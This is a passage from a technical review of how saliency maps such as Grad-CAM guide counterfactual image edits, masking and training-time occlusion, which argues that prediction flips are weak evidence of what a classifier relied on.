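The mask makes the edits smaller and easier to read, and barely reduces the number of flips. It also accounts for about half of the method's lead in COUT over the best earlier method in this test, which scored 0.437.

The gains are weaker evidence that Grad-CAM picked the right region. Almost any mask would raise SSIM, because the method rebuilds the original wherever the mask is low. A mask in the wrong place might also raise COUT by confining the change to fewer pixels. The position of the edits doesn't confirm the map, because the mask is why they fall mostly on the regions the map highlights, although Ntrougkas and colleagues say this overlap lets one read the edits as evidence for the verdict.

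### Other ways of finding the region

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the editable region at every step of the edit. It takes the gradient of the target class's loss at the current, partly edited picture and allows changes only at the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest gradients, plus a narrow border. The region can therefore follow a mouth as it turns into a smile. But later masks mark where the loss is sensitive in an already altered picture, so they are a weaker guide to the original prediction.

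*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* first edits the whole image, sums the gradients from that edit to make a mask, and then starts again with the edit confined to the mask. Both studies also ran their editor without a mask.

| Study | Flip rate, no mask | Flip rate, mask | COUT, no mask | COUT, mask | FID, no mask | FID, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ntrougkas and colleagues, faces | 100% | 99.8% | 0.617 | 0.815 | 21.25 | 18.65 |
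| Guo and colleagues, smiles | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 15.94 | 0.71 |
| *Simple Localized Counterfactuals*, zebras and horses | 100% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 70.1 | 48.6 |

In all three studies, the edits flip every prediction even without a mask, so masking could not have raised the flip rate. Its benefit is better image quality. COUT is a less reliable sign of this benefit, since masking lowered COUT for the smile edits.

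Guo and colleagues say their masks focus the generator on "causal regions", but concede in their discussion of limitations that such explanations are difficult to validate causally without known correct answers. Their ablation includes a fixed mask, which gave a flip rate of 99.7% and an FID of 4.21, but no mask of equal area in an unrelated part of the image. *MedDiME* (2026) uses a similar mask on medical images and also compares it with a fixed mask and with one based on how much each pixel has changed.

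Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, did try other regions. Their editor inserts or removes a finding, such as fluid around a lung. A learned gate controls how much of the edit applies at each location, and the editor then uses a mask made from the gate to paste the edited area into the original X-ray. They point out that pasting leaves the rest of the image intact but "does not guarantee that the chosen region is correct".

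They therefore replaced the gate with other gates of equal area and counted how many of 2,400 requests produced a valid edit. An edit was valid if it made the requested change, left other findings unchanged and passed a quality check.

| Gate | Valid edits |
|---|---|
| Learned for this image | 93.5% |
| Taken from another image | 88.8% |
| Shifted or random | 84.7% |

The right location helps, but much less than one might expect. In a related experiment that replaced both the gate and the final mask, the editor still made the requested change in 91.4% of cases, compared with 97.4% with the originals. A gate from another patient may work well partly because chest X-rays line up, so it covers similar anatomy. Afaq and Raza also note that matching the gates' areas doesn't ensure that the final masks are the same size.

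These numbers apply only to editing. The gate was trained on pairs of X-rays and on boxes around findings, and was not meant to show what a classifier relied on.

### Hiding regions during training

*CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* has a closer control, because its highlighted and random regions have the same shape as well as the same area. The study first trained a ResNet-18 on intact images and computed HiResCAM maps from it, which would equal Grad-CAM maps if read at the output of layer4. It then trained new networks on the original images plus four or eight copies of each, with one black square per copy covering between 5% and 30% of the image. The square was placed either at a random position or at one from the tenth of positions with the lowest or highest average saliency.

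The table gives accuracy on intact validation images, averaged over three training runs.

| Images | No square | Random | Low saliency | High saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, best setting of each method | 72.83% | 71.55% | 71.43% | 70.66% |
| CIFAR-100, best setting of each method | 62.65% | 62.76% | 63.51% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% hidden, four copies | n/a | 53.98% | 59.95% | 47.26% |

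On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the maps were a good guide. Hiding high-saliency squares during training hurt more than hiding random ones in every setting and every run. Hiding low-saliency squares hurt less than hiding random ones on average in every setting, and hiding small low-saliency squares gave better results than hiding none. Low-saliency squares that covered 30% of the image still hurt, possibly because a square that size is 55% as wide as the image and covers the centre wherever it fits.

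Every kind of square lowered accuracy on the malware images. High-saliency squares were again worse than random ones on average, by 0.21 to 2.00 percentage points, but low-saliency squares had no consistent advantage. The study suggests that a square in a picture of program code may destroy structure the classifier needs, or may land on empty padding and hide nothing.

The CIFAR-100 result supports using the maps to choose what to hide. But as with ROAR, the result comes from newly trained networks, not the one that produced the maps. Cutting squares from the edges might also work about as well as cutting them where saliency is low, since the subject of a photograph tends to be in the middle.

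Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, do the reverse and keep the highlighted regions, hoping to make networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. One version blacks out every pixel whose Grad-CAM value is below 80% of the map's mean. Another blurs the less relevant regions, and a third dims only the regions that a weaker network highlights but a ResNet-50 does not. They then retrain a small network on the masked images and attack it.

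The blurred version gave the largest reported gain against PGD, an attack that alters the picture in many small steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to about 10% at nearly every strength tested. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gave the same answer for every picture would also score 10%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was between 0.7% and 1.2%, close to the 1% expected by chance. The figures hardly changed as the attack grew five times stronger, which also looks more like chance performance than resistance to the attack.

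There were small gains above chance against FGSM, a one-step attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the weakest attack rose from 28.3% to 30.4% with the third kind of mask. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to a focus on more stable features. They didn't retrain on randomly masked pictures, so the gains could have come from retraining on altered pictures of any kind.

### Why a flip says little about the original evidence

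*Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) scores explanations by whether changing their highest-ranked regions can flip a detector's classification. This is a reasonable way to compare explanations as guides to editing, but a flip shows only that some new content in the region, combined with the rest of the image, is sufficient for the other classification. The original content may have played no part in the first classification.

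Suppose that the lead of "fake" over "real" is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from region A and $b$ from region B. In the original picture $a = 0$ and $b = 3$. Filling region A with something neutral leaves the lead at 3. But if an editor can paint strong signs of a real face there and bring $a$ down to −4, the lead becomes −1 and the verdict flips. With $a_{\min}$ as the lowest value the editor can reach, an edit in region A flips the verdict when

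$$a - a_{\min} > a + b$$

This simplifies to $-a_{\min} > b$. The original contribution of region A cancels, so the condition depends only on whether the new content can outweigh the evidence in region B. Real networks don't simply add regions up, but an editor that follows the classifier's gradient searches for this kind of content.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct test in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. Their editor fills a region with generated content, guided by the classifier's gradient, and leaves every other pixel unchanged. They used it to make a ResNet-50 classify zebras as sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and sorrels as zebras in about 2,000 photographs. In one experiment they chose the region with 11 saliency methods. In another, with the same editor settings, they paired photographs at random with irregular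 masks from the generator's training data.

| How they chose the region | Share of the image | Flip rate | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 20% | 98.4% | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 20% | 97.4% | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 20% | 87.1% | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 20% | 86.0% | 0.50 |
| At random | 10–20% | 87.6% | 0.85 |

The random masks flipped as many predictions as the Grad-CAM regions while covering no more of the image, and their COUT was higher. The 87.1% alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Grad-CAM found the evidence behind the predictions.

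The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the irregular masks may reach more parts of an animal than a compact Grad-CAM region does. Pixel gradients may have done well for a similar reason, since their maps are more scattered. Still, occlusion had the lowest flip rate of all 11 methods, even though its maps are made by measuring the effect of removing parts of the image, so a region's flip rate is evidently a poor measure of how much its original content mattered.

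Sobieski and colleagues argue that confining an edit allows causal conclusions about the classifier. They are right about the effect of the edit itself. If only the pixels of a bird's head have changed, the new head caused the new label. Even this conclusion is less certain with the soft mask of Ntrougkas and colleagues, because pixels outside the bright region also change slightly.

If replacing the head changes the label, that doesn't show that the original head was the reason for the original label. In one photograph, Sobieski and colleagues could change the label from "cat" to "tiger" by giving tiger colouring to either the paws alone or the snout alone. Someone who had tried only the snout might have concluded that the classifier recognised the cat by its face.

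### Comparisons that would support a stronger claim

Showing that the map gives a better place to edit than chance would requires running the same editor at the same strength with an equally large mask somewhere else. This would be easy for the deepfake edits, because the mask $M$ averages 0.5, so the inverted mask $1 - M$ does too, and it is largest where the map is lowest. Since almost every verdict flips at the usual strength, the useful comparison is the edit strength needed to flip the verdict with each mask.

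Testing whether the original content mattered requires replacing it with content that wasn't optimised to change the verdict, and comparing the result with control regions of equal area. Ntrougkas and colleagues come close to such a test. When they rebuilt the pictures without any free or guided steps, no verdict flipped, so passing a picture through the generator isn't enough to change the verdict. But they didn't report a run with the generator free and the detector's guidance switched off. In that run, the generator would follow its prompt, "A real face", and repaint the highlighted region as an ordinary face. If verdicts flipped more often than with the inverted mask, the original pixels in that region probably carried evidence of manipulation.

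Neither Ntrougkas and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report either comparison. Afaq and Raza moved the mask, as did the malware study, but their experiments didn't test what a given classifier had relied on.

*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) tested the effect of removing image regions chosen by people. Experts marked the parts of photographs that explained labels such as "symmetric" or "diagonal", and a ResNet-50 learned to predict the same labels. Blurring the experts' regions lowered the class score by 1.02 on average, compared with 0.16 for random masks of equal area. Filling the regions with the mean colour instead lowered the score by 2.03, compared with 0.38 for random masks, and made the network drop the label in 21% of cases, compared with 3%. This is good evidence that the marked regions contributed to the ResNet-50's scores, at least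 for these two fills. The study also computed Grad-CAM maps for the same network and compared them with the experts' outlines, but its published removal results don't include them.
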